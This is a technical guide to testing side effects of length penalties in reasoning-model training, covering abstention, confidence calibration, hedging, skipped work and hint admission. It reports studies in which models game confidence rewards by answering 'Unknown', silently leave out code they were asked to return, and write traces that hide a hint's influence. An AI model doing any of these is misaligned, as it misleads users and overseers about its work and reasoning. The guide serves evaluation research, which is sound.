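Most developers will use a language model to label the responses, and its errors matter most when wrongful abstention is rare. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabelled 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a true wrongful abstention rate of 5% would appear as 16%. The developer should hand-label a sample of responses to the answerable questions specifically, then correct the measured rate or use a better judge. Gu and colleagues' judge matched human labels of abstention about 96% of the time.

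Small changes in wrongful abstention also take many samples to detect. Gu and colleagues measured a rise from 5.9% to 7.6%. By the formula used earlier, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 3,400 independent samples from each model.

#### Abstentions on hard questions

An abstention on a hard but answerable question counts as giving up only if it fails the continuation test, in which the developer removes the abstention and lets the model continue. If a right answer is worth 100,000 tokens to the user and 4,000 more tokens raise the solve rate from 0 to 2%, the expected gain is only 2,000 tokens, so declining was the better choice. If the same 4,000 tokens raise the solve rate to 15%, the expected gain is 15,000 tokens, so the model gave up.

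The wording of the reply also matters in these cases. If the problem has a solution, "This can't be solved" is false and may stop the user from trying elsewhere, whereas "I haven't been able to solve this" is true and leaves the user free to ask for a longer attempt. A developer can score the two replies separately, as Peng and colleagues did with their two ways to decline.

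## Testing stated confidence and hedging

A model that answers a question can still warn the user that it may be wrong, either with a number ("70% confident") or with a hedge ("probably"). Accuracy tests don't show whether a length term has changed either one. The two need separate tests because a hedge can disappear, while a model whose output format requires a confidence figure will keep producing one, whether or not it is accurate.

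### Measures of stated confidence

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence a model states and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − correctness)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The developer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Bins with more answers get more weight:

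ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets seven right, and it states 50% on the other ten and gets five right. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the seven right answers in the first bin add 0.01 each, the three wrong ones add 0.81 each, and every answer in the second bin adds 0.25. The total is 5.0, so the Brier score is 5.0 / 20 = 0.25.

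A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows what happens if the model gives the same 20 answers but states different confidence levels:

| Confidence on the two sets of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
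| 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. AUROC is the same in the first two rows because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't detect overconfidence.

ECE can also change while the model's stated confidence stays the same. If a model always states 90% and a length term lowers its accuracy from 80% to 70%, ECE doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that four reasoning models had higher ECE on question sets where they were less accurate, with correlations between −0.69 and −1. Reporting accuracy and average confidence side by side shows which changed.

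In a small test, even a perfectly calibrated model has some ECE by chance. If its answers fall evenly into ten bins, it will score about 0.10 with 100 answers, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

A length term makes a model reason less, which could make its stated confidence less accurate if the missing reasoning would have helped it judge its answers. Four studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps models judge their answers.

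*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary chat versions on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The true count may differ slightly, because the published tables list identical figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also cut reasoning traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, calibration improved steadily with more of the trace, although accuracy hardly changed. Adding "Wait" to finished traces to force more reasoning did not consistently help.

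How the model uses its tokens seems to matter more than how many it uses. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from one model's traces, ECE on the trivia set TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no trace. A length term that removes these steps could harm calibration in a similar way. However, a model that learns to write shorter traces may also learn to judge its answers from them, and editing finished traces can't test this.

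Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, forced a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason for set numbers of tokens on 270 questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, AUROC rose even though accuracy did not. Podolak and Verma conclude that stated confidence is trustworthy only after such reasoning. But even then, the model's stated confidence averaged about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, or about 89% overall, which is 26 points above its accuracy.

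*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, hid the confidence level scientists had assigned to each, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict it. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens. On a similar task about causes of cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to its starting level of 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

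Mei and colleagues found both patterns when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only a little, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. On questions the models got wrong at every effort level, ECE equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

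| Study | Questions | How length varied | Correct confidence | Measure | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Factual | Cutting traces, or adding "Wait" | Model's chance of being right | ECE, Brier, AUROC | Better as the trace unfolds, then flat |
| Podolak and Verma | Factual and mathematical | Forced budgets | Model's chance of being right | AUROC | Better |
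| Lacombe and colleagues | Climate and cancer statements | Budget setting | Experts' confidence in the statement | Average overstatement | Worse |
| Mei and colleagues | Science, general and factual | Effort setting | Model's chance of being right | ECE | Better where accuracy rises, worse where it stalls |

The Gemini result is the easiest to reconcile with the others because it concerns a different kind of confidence. The model had to predict how sure scientists were, but it did not have to estimate how likely its predictions were to be correct. A model could overstate the scientists' confidence and still accurately estimate its own reliability.

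The first two studies are also consistent with each other. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, and the first few hundred tokens helped a great deal. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to traces the model had already finished, by which point most of that gain had probably occurred.

Mei and colleagues' explanation is that calibration improves where extra reasoning finds more right answers. This fits their own results but not all of the others, because in both of the favourable studies calibration improved on factual questions while accuracy stayed flat. The starting point may again explain the difference, since even o3-mini's low setting includes some reasoning. The models also differ, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

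The way researchers measure confidence can reverse a result, even with the same model and questions. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images, reasoning mostly worsened calibration when confidence was measured by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but improved it in all 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in the length of a reasoning trace and changes in confidence.

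### The missing experiment

All of these studies varied how long a model reasons when it is used, not the reward that trained it. No published study appears to have measured calibration before and after training with a length term in the reward. The closest is by Zeng and colleagues, who compared shortened models with their originals but did not test stated confidence. Their results suggest that other tests can't replace a test of stated confidence, because the L1 training that lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score by 10 points raised its accuracy on questions in 29 languages by 2.3 points.

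The missing experiment would give the starting model, the control run and the length-trained model the same questions, let each reason for as long as it chooses, and ask for its confidence in each answer. If the length-trained model turned out to be more overconfident than the control run, a swap would help explain why. The control model would read the length-trained model's traces and state its own confidence in their answers:

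- If its confidence is well calibrated, the short traces contain enough information and the length-trained model has become worse at judging it.
- If its confidence is also poor, the short traces probably lack the information.

There is some evidence that one model can judge another's answers this way. Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's traces without seeing its stated confidence. At about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

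The same experiment should record trace length, because some developers treat a long trace as a sign that the answer may be wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. A length term that makes all traces similar in length would weaken this signal, and it could also weaken signals that seem unrelated to length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after correcting for output length. A developer who relies on any of these signals should test it again after training.

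### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Right-or-wrong rewards give a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer, and nothing in them depends on the confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect and proposed a remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts the Brier score for that answer:

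reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

If a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its expected Brier loss is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so honesty gives the highest reward. The expected reward is then p − p × (1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be right.

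A model that is right 30% of the time has an expected loss of 0.57 if it states 90% confidence and 0.21 if it states 30%, so stating its confidence honestly lowers the expected loss by 0.36. If the model needs 300 tokens to judge its confidence, a length penalty of λ = 0.00002 per token reduces the reward by only 0.006.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs to reason from. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages over six other sets of questions:

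| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the HotpotQA ECE of 0.37 equals the error rate, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. It is lower than the starting model's ECE because accuracy rose. The other datasets give clearer evidence of harm, since accuracy barely changed there and ECE still rose from 0.40 to 0.46. For the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE on those datasets rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

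RLCR's ECE of 0.03 is about the lowest that a test of 1,000 questions can measure. Its ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still large. The separate classifier came fairly close to RLCR, but it requires running a second large model. On mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for right-or-wrong training, and accuracy was almost the same.

### Combining a confidence reward with a length term

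Damani and colleagues report that responses gradually got longer during RLCR training as the uncertainty analysis improved. A length penalty would instead favor shorter responses. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA responses fell from 249 tokens to 113, its Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.23, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis therefore improved the Brier score by 0.02 but added 136 tokens, so a per-token penalty λ above about 0.00015 would outweigh that improvement. He and colleagues tested a penalty of 1 / 6,144 per token, which is slightly above that threshold and so could teach a model to skip the analysis.

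The combination also changes the incentive to persist. In the stopping example, if the model states its true chance of being right every time, RLCR gives an expected reward of 0.20² = 0.04 for stopping and 0.35² = 0.1225 for persisting. The gain from persisting is only 0.0825, compared with 0.15 under right-or-wrong scoring. A third option is to reply "Unknown" after 200 tokens with a stated confidence of 0, which is a wrong answer with perfect calibration:

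| Length charge with RLCR (λ = 0.00002) | Guess at 1,000 | Persist to 9,000 | "Unknown" at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | **0.123** | 0 |
| Every response | **0.020** | −0.058 | −0.004 |
| Correct responses only | 0.036 | **0.060** | 0 |

When every response carries a length penalty, persisting earns less than replying "Unknown" unless the longer attempt has at least a 42% chance of success. These figures apply when the model states the same confidence for all its attempts at a problem. If it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, persisting earns more, up to what a simple right-or-wrong reward would give before the length penalty. The safer starting point is again to penalize length only in correct responses and not divide by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues also left out that division.

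#### When models exploit the reward

A badly designed confidence reward can teach a model to answer "Unknown" even without a length term. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. If a developer doubles the Brier term in RLCR, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p × (2p − 1), where p is the model's probability of being correct. This is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is a higher reward than an honest attempt would be expected to earn on any problem the model would probably get wrong.

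Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward and measured accuracy on a modified HotpotQA:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The doubled term cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on another, so a trial on a single dataset can miss the problem. Among the rewards that models can't exploit this way, right-or-wrong scoring generally left models the most overconfident.

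Calibration scores alone won't reveal that a model has given up on answering correctly. When Damani and colleagues replaced the reward's Brier term with a logarithmic one in a small prediction task, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible, but its accuracy was also 0.00.

They also warn that rewarding abstention can make a model attempt fewer problems. In their comparison, a right answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5, so abstaining had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was below 50%. A model that stops trying such problems can't learn to solve them. The concern is sound, but their results don't demonstrate it, because the model scored 62.1% when told never to abstain, the same as RLCR. A length penalty would make the problem worse. If every response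 lost λ = 0.00002 per token, a 9,000-token attempt would need about a 68% chance of success to match the expected reward of a 200-token abstention.

#### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The first estimate is trained to match the model's solve rate on the problem, and the second to match whether its answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, this gave a 52.5% lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the best method that asks for confidence only once. The first estimate could help a developer decide how many tokens to allow. But a low estimate may be perfectly calibrated and still reflect a habit of stopping early, which lowers the solve rate.

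### Whether hedging words match confidence

Numerical confidence is easier to score than verbal hedges because "probably" has no fixed value. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether each model at least uses its hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan sampled several responses to each question and measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of other responses that did not contradict it. They averaged this figure for each hedge, across 13 models and 11 datasets.

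Within one dataset, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's internal confidence with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Much of the apparent agreement in how most models ranked their hedges across datasets came from counting "no hedge" as an option. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For many models, whether a sentence has a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it has.

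Internal confidence of this kind measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer has high internal confidence in it. This matters for length terms because Nohara and colleagues found that models with shorter reasoning can give more consistent answers while their most common answer is right on fewer problems. Such a model could sound more certain and mislead users more often, even if its stated confidence matched its internal confidence perfectly.

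In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches the model's internal confidence. A second model then rewrites the response with suitable hedges. The reward also includes accuracy and ordinary calibration, because matching internal confidence doesn't guarantee either. A developer could use the same two-step method to protect hedges from a length penalty, since the second model would add them after the length-penalized training.

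### Testing numbers and wording separately

The wording test should come first, in a separate conversation, because asking for a confidence figure may prompt the model to hedge. The developer gives all three models the same questions without mentioning uncertainty. A judge reads the final answers without the traces and marks each one as hedged or not. The judge should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the answer is correct. Hedged answers should be counted separately for each task because the meaning of a hedge varies between tasks.

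Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 780 right:

| | Control run | Length-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 200 | 40 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of unhedged answers | 85% | 79% |
| Wrong answers without a hedge | 120 | 200 |

Overall accuracy is the same, and a hedge means the same thing in both models, but the length-trained model gives 80 more wrong answers without a hedge. Counting hedges alone wouldn't show this harm, because a model could also hedge less by dropping unnecessary hedges from right answers, which would leave the number of unhedged wrong answers at 120.

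For the numerical test, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Ask each model for an answer, then ask in a follow-up message for the chance that it is right, from 0 to 100. Use the same wording for every model.
2. Report accuracy, average confidence, the Brier score, ECE and AUROC together.
3. Report the same figures separately for easy and hard problems.
4. Report average confidence on wrong answers.
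5. Repeat the test with the confidence request in the original prompt if the product will use one, and record how many tokens the model spends on judging its confidence.

Asking for confidence in a follow-up message matters because a length term that counts the whole output may have taught the model to keep its confidence statement short. If the model is well calibrated in the follow-up but not in a single response, it can still judge its answers, and the developer may only need to change how it prompts for confidence.

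An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap between accuracy and average confidence requires about 1,250 independent answers from each model, assuming a Brier score near 0.20.

The two tests can give different results. If the confidence scores stay accurate but the hedges disappear, the developer can exempt the final answer from the length count, or use the scores to add hedges afterwards. If the hedges remain but the scores become less accurate, a confidence reward such as RLCR is the more direct remedy. The developer should then repeat the persistence tests to check that the model still attempts hard problems.

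## Testing for skipped work and missing signs of doubt in the reasoning

A model can give the right answer with well-judged confidence without doing the work. For example, it might call 2,039 prime after only two divisions. Length training could make such shortcuts more common. It could also remove remarks such as "wait, that can't be right", which show a reader where the reasoning is weak. A developer has to read the trace and the whole output, as well as the final answer, to test for either problem.

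### Training runs made to look for side effects

In early 2026, two researchers trained models with a length term in the reward to find out what it changed besides length. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct responses, but left out the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained their main model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,400 mathematics problems with eight responses to each. The length-trained version had 100 steps at α = 0.4, and the control had 100 steps at α = 0. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model the same way and also tested the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

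At its shortest, Qwen3-4B's output was about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to stay about the same, but each check used only one response to each of 30 problems. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the check could have missed a drop of several points.

#### Spelling errors

The first test for shortcuts used a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant". The model had to count the mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-4B usually recited the text, checking each word, and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After training at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%.

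In about half of its 16 failed attempts, the length-trained model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that it contained no errors. The remaining 8 or so failures are close to the starting model's 6, so this shortcut could account for most of the extra failures.

The model chose between the two methods at the beginning of the trace, before it had written anything to trim. The length term had therefore changed its plan as well as its wording. This change carried over to a task unlike any in training, which used only math problems. When prompted to think step by step, the model went back to checking word by word, so it could still check this way but no longer did so unprompted.

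The 10-point fall, about 2.3 standard errors as calculated earlier, is measured against the starting model. Without the control run's score on the same text, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the length term and how much from 100 steps of training on mathematics.

#### Code left out of a rewrite

The second test used a benchmark for restructuring code. The model received the code of a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete working program. The researchers took 50 responses per task from the starting model, the control run and their most compressed model, which had trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

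The compressed model's accuracy dropped sharply on two tasks. In both, it wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before where the extracted method had been, leaving out the methods after it.

None of the missing methods needed any changes. To test whether that mattered, the researchers reordered the code so that at least one later method called the extracted one and had to be edited. Accuracy recovered fully, so the model had apparently been leaving out only text that it would otherwise have copied unchanged.

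A language model given the reasoning traces could not tell which responses would leave out code, because the decision did not appear in the tested model's reasoning. A developer relying on the trace would therefore have missed this shortcut, but comparing the methods in the input with those in the output would have revealed it immediately.

The researchers describe this as a nuanced kind of laziness that respects the essence of the task. That description is fair if a programmer merges the new function into the old file by hand. But if a tool overwrites the old file with the model's output, the omitted methods are lost and the program may stop working. The model also failed to follow the prompt, which had asked for the full code.

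The reward is a likely explanation, because it counts tokens in the answer as well as the trace, and a mathematics answer rarely needs long passages of copied text. A developer who wants complete documents or programs could count only reasoning tokens, or include some training tasks where a checker rejects incomplete output. The comparison is also imperfect because the compressed model had 60 more training steps than the control run.

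#### Refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers also gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. A judge model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals, which gave reasons, and hard refusals, which were short and strict. The researchers expected length training to favour the two simplest responses, hard refusal and full compliance.

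Only the first part of the prediction came true. Hard refusals rose in all three models, by about 5, 8 and 3 percentage points. These rises are between 2.4 and 7.1 times their reported standard errors. Soft refusals fell, while the two kinds of compliance changed little and in no consistent direction. The models were about as willing to help as before, but they gave fewer reasons when they declined.

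For ordinary chat, a judge compared the answers of the length-trained Qwen3-4B and its control run on 100 real user prompts. It looked for confident false claims, confusion or wavering, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. The two had nearly identical results.

A comparison of this size can rule out a drastic change but not a modest one. If a fault rose from 5% of answers to 10%, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The judge saw only the answers, so the test did not assess the reasoning behind them.

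The researchers conclude that length training increased shortcuts but had no critically bad side effects. They add that all their models were small and that they could not shorten the output further without damaging the models' abilities. They examined the two shortcut tasks closely to understand the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is. Their conclusion is reasonable for these models, but two tasks are too few to show that omissions are usually harmless.

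### Counting doubt

Most studies measure doubt in a trace by searching for particular words. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 find passages where four reasoning models expressed uncertainty, and checked which words appeared there. "Wait" was in 73.0% of the passages and "maybe" in 32.9%. Their final list has nine words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might and check.

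Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used longer lists and three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-correction | wait, hold on, let me verify, scratch that |
| Hedging | perhaps, probably, it seems, roughly |
| Knowledge gaps | I don't know, unclear, not specified |

Such lists are quick to apply but imprecise. "Roughly" may introduce a deliberate estimate, and "wait" may come from a word problem about a bus queue. Nearly identical phrases can also fall into different categories. For example, "I'm unsure" is on the hedging list, but "I'm not sure" is on the list of knowledge gaps. A developer should read a sample of the matches before trusting the totals.

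#### Why raw counts mislead

Arora and Zanette found that the average number of backtracks (points where the model reconsiders an earlier step) per answer on MATH500 fell from 19.14 to 6.39 after length training. Shorter traces could explain most or all of this 67% fall, so it isn't clear evidence of a large loss of self-checking. A shorter trace has less room for backtracking, and on the same test, α = 0.4 reduced average length by 59% in their 7-billion-parameter model and by 74% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

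Some of those backtracks were unnecessary. When Arora and Zanette asked the original 7B model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page, discussing whether the answer might differ in binary, Boolean algebra or Python. The model trained at α = 0.4 answered in a few sentences.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes the simplest problem. The two researchers who tested for side effects did this for the word "wait", which made up most of the backtracking phrases they found. Their results point in different directions:

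- During mathematics training with the length term, the rate per token fell. The longest correct response to a problem usually had a higher rate than the shortest, so rewarding short responses also rewarded low rates.
- On multiple-choice questions where the model had followed a hint, the length-trained model and the control run had about the same rate overall.
- Among the shorter responses to those questions, the length-trained model had a higher rate than either the control run or the starting model.

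These findings can all be true at once if long responses contain more doubt per token and length training changes how many responses are long. Here is an invented example:

| | Control run | Length-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, short responses | 4 | 6 |
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, long responses | 12 | 12 |
| Share of all tokens in short responses | 20% | 80% |
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens overall | 10.4 | 7.2 |

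The overall rate of expressed doubt falls by 31%, even though the length-trained model's rate is at least as high as the control run's at both lengths. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Comparing responses of the same length is therefore better than comparing overall rates, but the two models' responses may then be to problems of different difficulty. A problem that took the control run 4,000 tokens may take the length-trained model 1,000. The length-trained model's 1,000-token responses would then be to harder problems, on average, than the control run's, and harder problems probably cause more doubt. The developer should compare responses of similar length to the same problems. This requires many samples per problem, because the two models' response lengths may barely overlap.

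### Whether voiced doubt does any work

A fall in doubt matters most if the doubt was helping the model. Kim and colleagues argue that it often does. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model that works step by step can drift from the correct path without producing a visible contradiction.
2. If it corrects itself only when it sees an error, nothing will prompt it to go back.
3. The model's internal state may contain a sign that something is wrong, but each new token depends on the text so far, so an unwritten doubt cannot guide the next steps.
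4. Writing "wait, is that correct?" puts the doubt into the text, where it can lead to a check.

They also prove a result about how soon the model's uncertainty falls to a chosen level:

expected steps ≤ (initial uncertainty − target uncertainty) / (ρ × δ)

Here ρ is the lowest chance that the model writes a word of doubt at any step, and δ is the smallest amount by which such a word reduces the model's uncertainty. With an initial uncertainty of 3 bits, a target of 0.5 bits, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2,500 steps. If length training halved ρ and changed nothing else, the limit would double to 5,000.

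The proof gives less support than it appears to. It assumes that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least δ while uncertainty is high, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can become sure of a wrong one. The third step is too strong because a language model generates each token using internal activations from earlier positions as well as the text, so a doubt may affect later steps without appearing in words.

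#### Adding and removing doubt

Kim and colleagues collected wrong responses from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the models continue. Some continuations began with a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", that did not identify any error. With such a cue, around 15% of the wrong responses recovered. Without one, recovery was less common and fell almost to zero when the cut came at 90%.

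This design includes only failures, so it can't show how often the same cue would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The risk is real because the models' own doubts are often misplaced. In four reasoning models, Kim and colleagues examined corrections that began from suspicion alone, with no visible error. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections occurred in traces that had actually gone wrong. They argue that a noisy warning is still better than none when errors are otherwise invisible. That depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and a length term increases that harm.

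Removing doubt lowered accuracy. When the researchers blocked the nine words during use, two DeepSeek models lost around 10%, though the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. To prevent that, the researchers asked each model to solve problems without voicing uncertainty, kept 800 correct traces, and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After training on traces without doubt | Fall in points (rounded) |
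|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 7 |

This evidence comes closest to showing what a length term might do, because the models got worse even though every training trace was correct. With 30 problems, and assuming one response per problem, the drop is about 3.2 standard errors for the largest model but only 1.6 for the 7B DeepSeek model. All five models got worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

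The cause is less certain. Kim and colleagues say the training traces differed from the models' natural ones only in lacking doubt. But an instruction to proceed directly probably also shortened the traces and removed checks, and the problems a model can solve under that instruction are probably easier. Training on a second set of 800 natural traces for the same problems would have separated the effect of removing doubt from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

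#### Less hedging with the same self-correction

Different kinds of doubt need not change together. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to have better-calibrated confidence. They stopped each trace at several points, forced the model to answer, and used a small network that reads the model's internal state to estimate its confidence. The reward was:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × (confidence at promising points − confidence at unpromising points)

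Correctness is scored as 1 or −1, and a point counts as promising if at least half of the answers forced there are right. The reward doesn't depend on words of doubt or on length.

On AIME 2025, the trained model wrote fewer hedges and fewer admissions of missing knowledge per response than either the starting model or a model trained with ordinary GRPO, but it corrected itself about as often. A single total for all expressions of doubt would have hidden this difference between categories. Per token, the model largely kept the starting model's rates in all three categories, which is another reason to report both per-response and per-token rates.

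The ordinary GRPO run is just as useful for judging a length term, because it markedly reduced self-correction per token although its reward had no length term either. Counting signs of doubt therefore requires a control run as much as measuring accuracy does. Both runs had a limit of 8,000 tokens, which may have discouraged long checks, but the shared limit can't explain the difference between them.

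The GRPO-trained model still scored 37.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 29.3% for the starting model and 36.0% for the confidence-trained one. It improved despite losing many of its self-corrections. This limits how far the fine-tuning results of Kim and colleagues apply to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to avoid errors as well as catch them. A fall in voiced doubt is a reason to test the model further, but it is not evidence of harm by itself.

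### Does the model admit that a hint drove its answer?

A trace can also leave out the real reason for an answer. To test for this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. The admission rate is the share of switched answers whose traces do.

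Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and concluded that length training makes models less open about hints. The two researchers who tested for side effects concluded the opposite. They used about 5,000 questions, several kinds of hint, and a judge model that counted a trace only if the model wrote that its answer depended on the hint. Such statements became more common as the length term got stronger, even in the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

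#### What counts as an admission

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it is B, but I should work this out for myself", and then chooses B. A keyword search counts this as an admission, while the stricter judge does not, because the trace denies the hint's influence. An invented set of 100 switched answers shows how the two measures can move apart:

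| What the trace does | Before length training | After length training |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer depends on the hint | 10 | 25 |
| Mentions the hint but not as a reason | 60 | 20 |
| Does not mention the hint | 30 | 55 |
| Admission rate by keyword | 70% | 45% |
| Admission rate by dependence | 10% | 25% |

Both rates accurately describe the same traces. After training, the model in this example gives the hint as its reason more often, but it also omits the hint more often. A developer should report all three rows.

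Keyword lists can be even looser. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses a list that includes "Hint" and "You think", but also "I agree", which a model might write about something else.

Admission rates also differed quite a bit depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. When the two researchers tried to reproduce the earlier results with the looser definition, they had to try several positions. All but one of the models then matched within the 95% interval. For their own tests, they put the hint in the middle, where it caused the most switches.

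#### Length and follow-up questions

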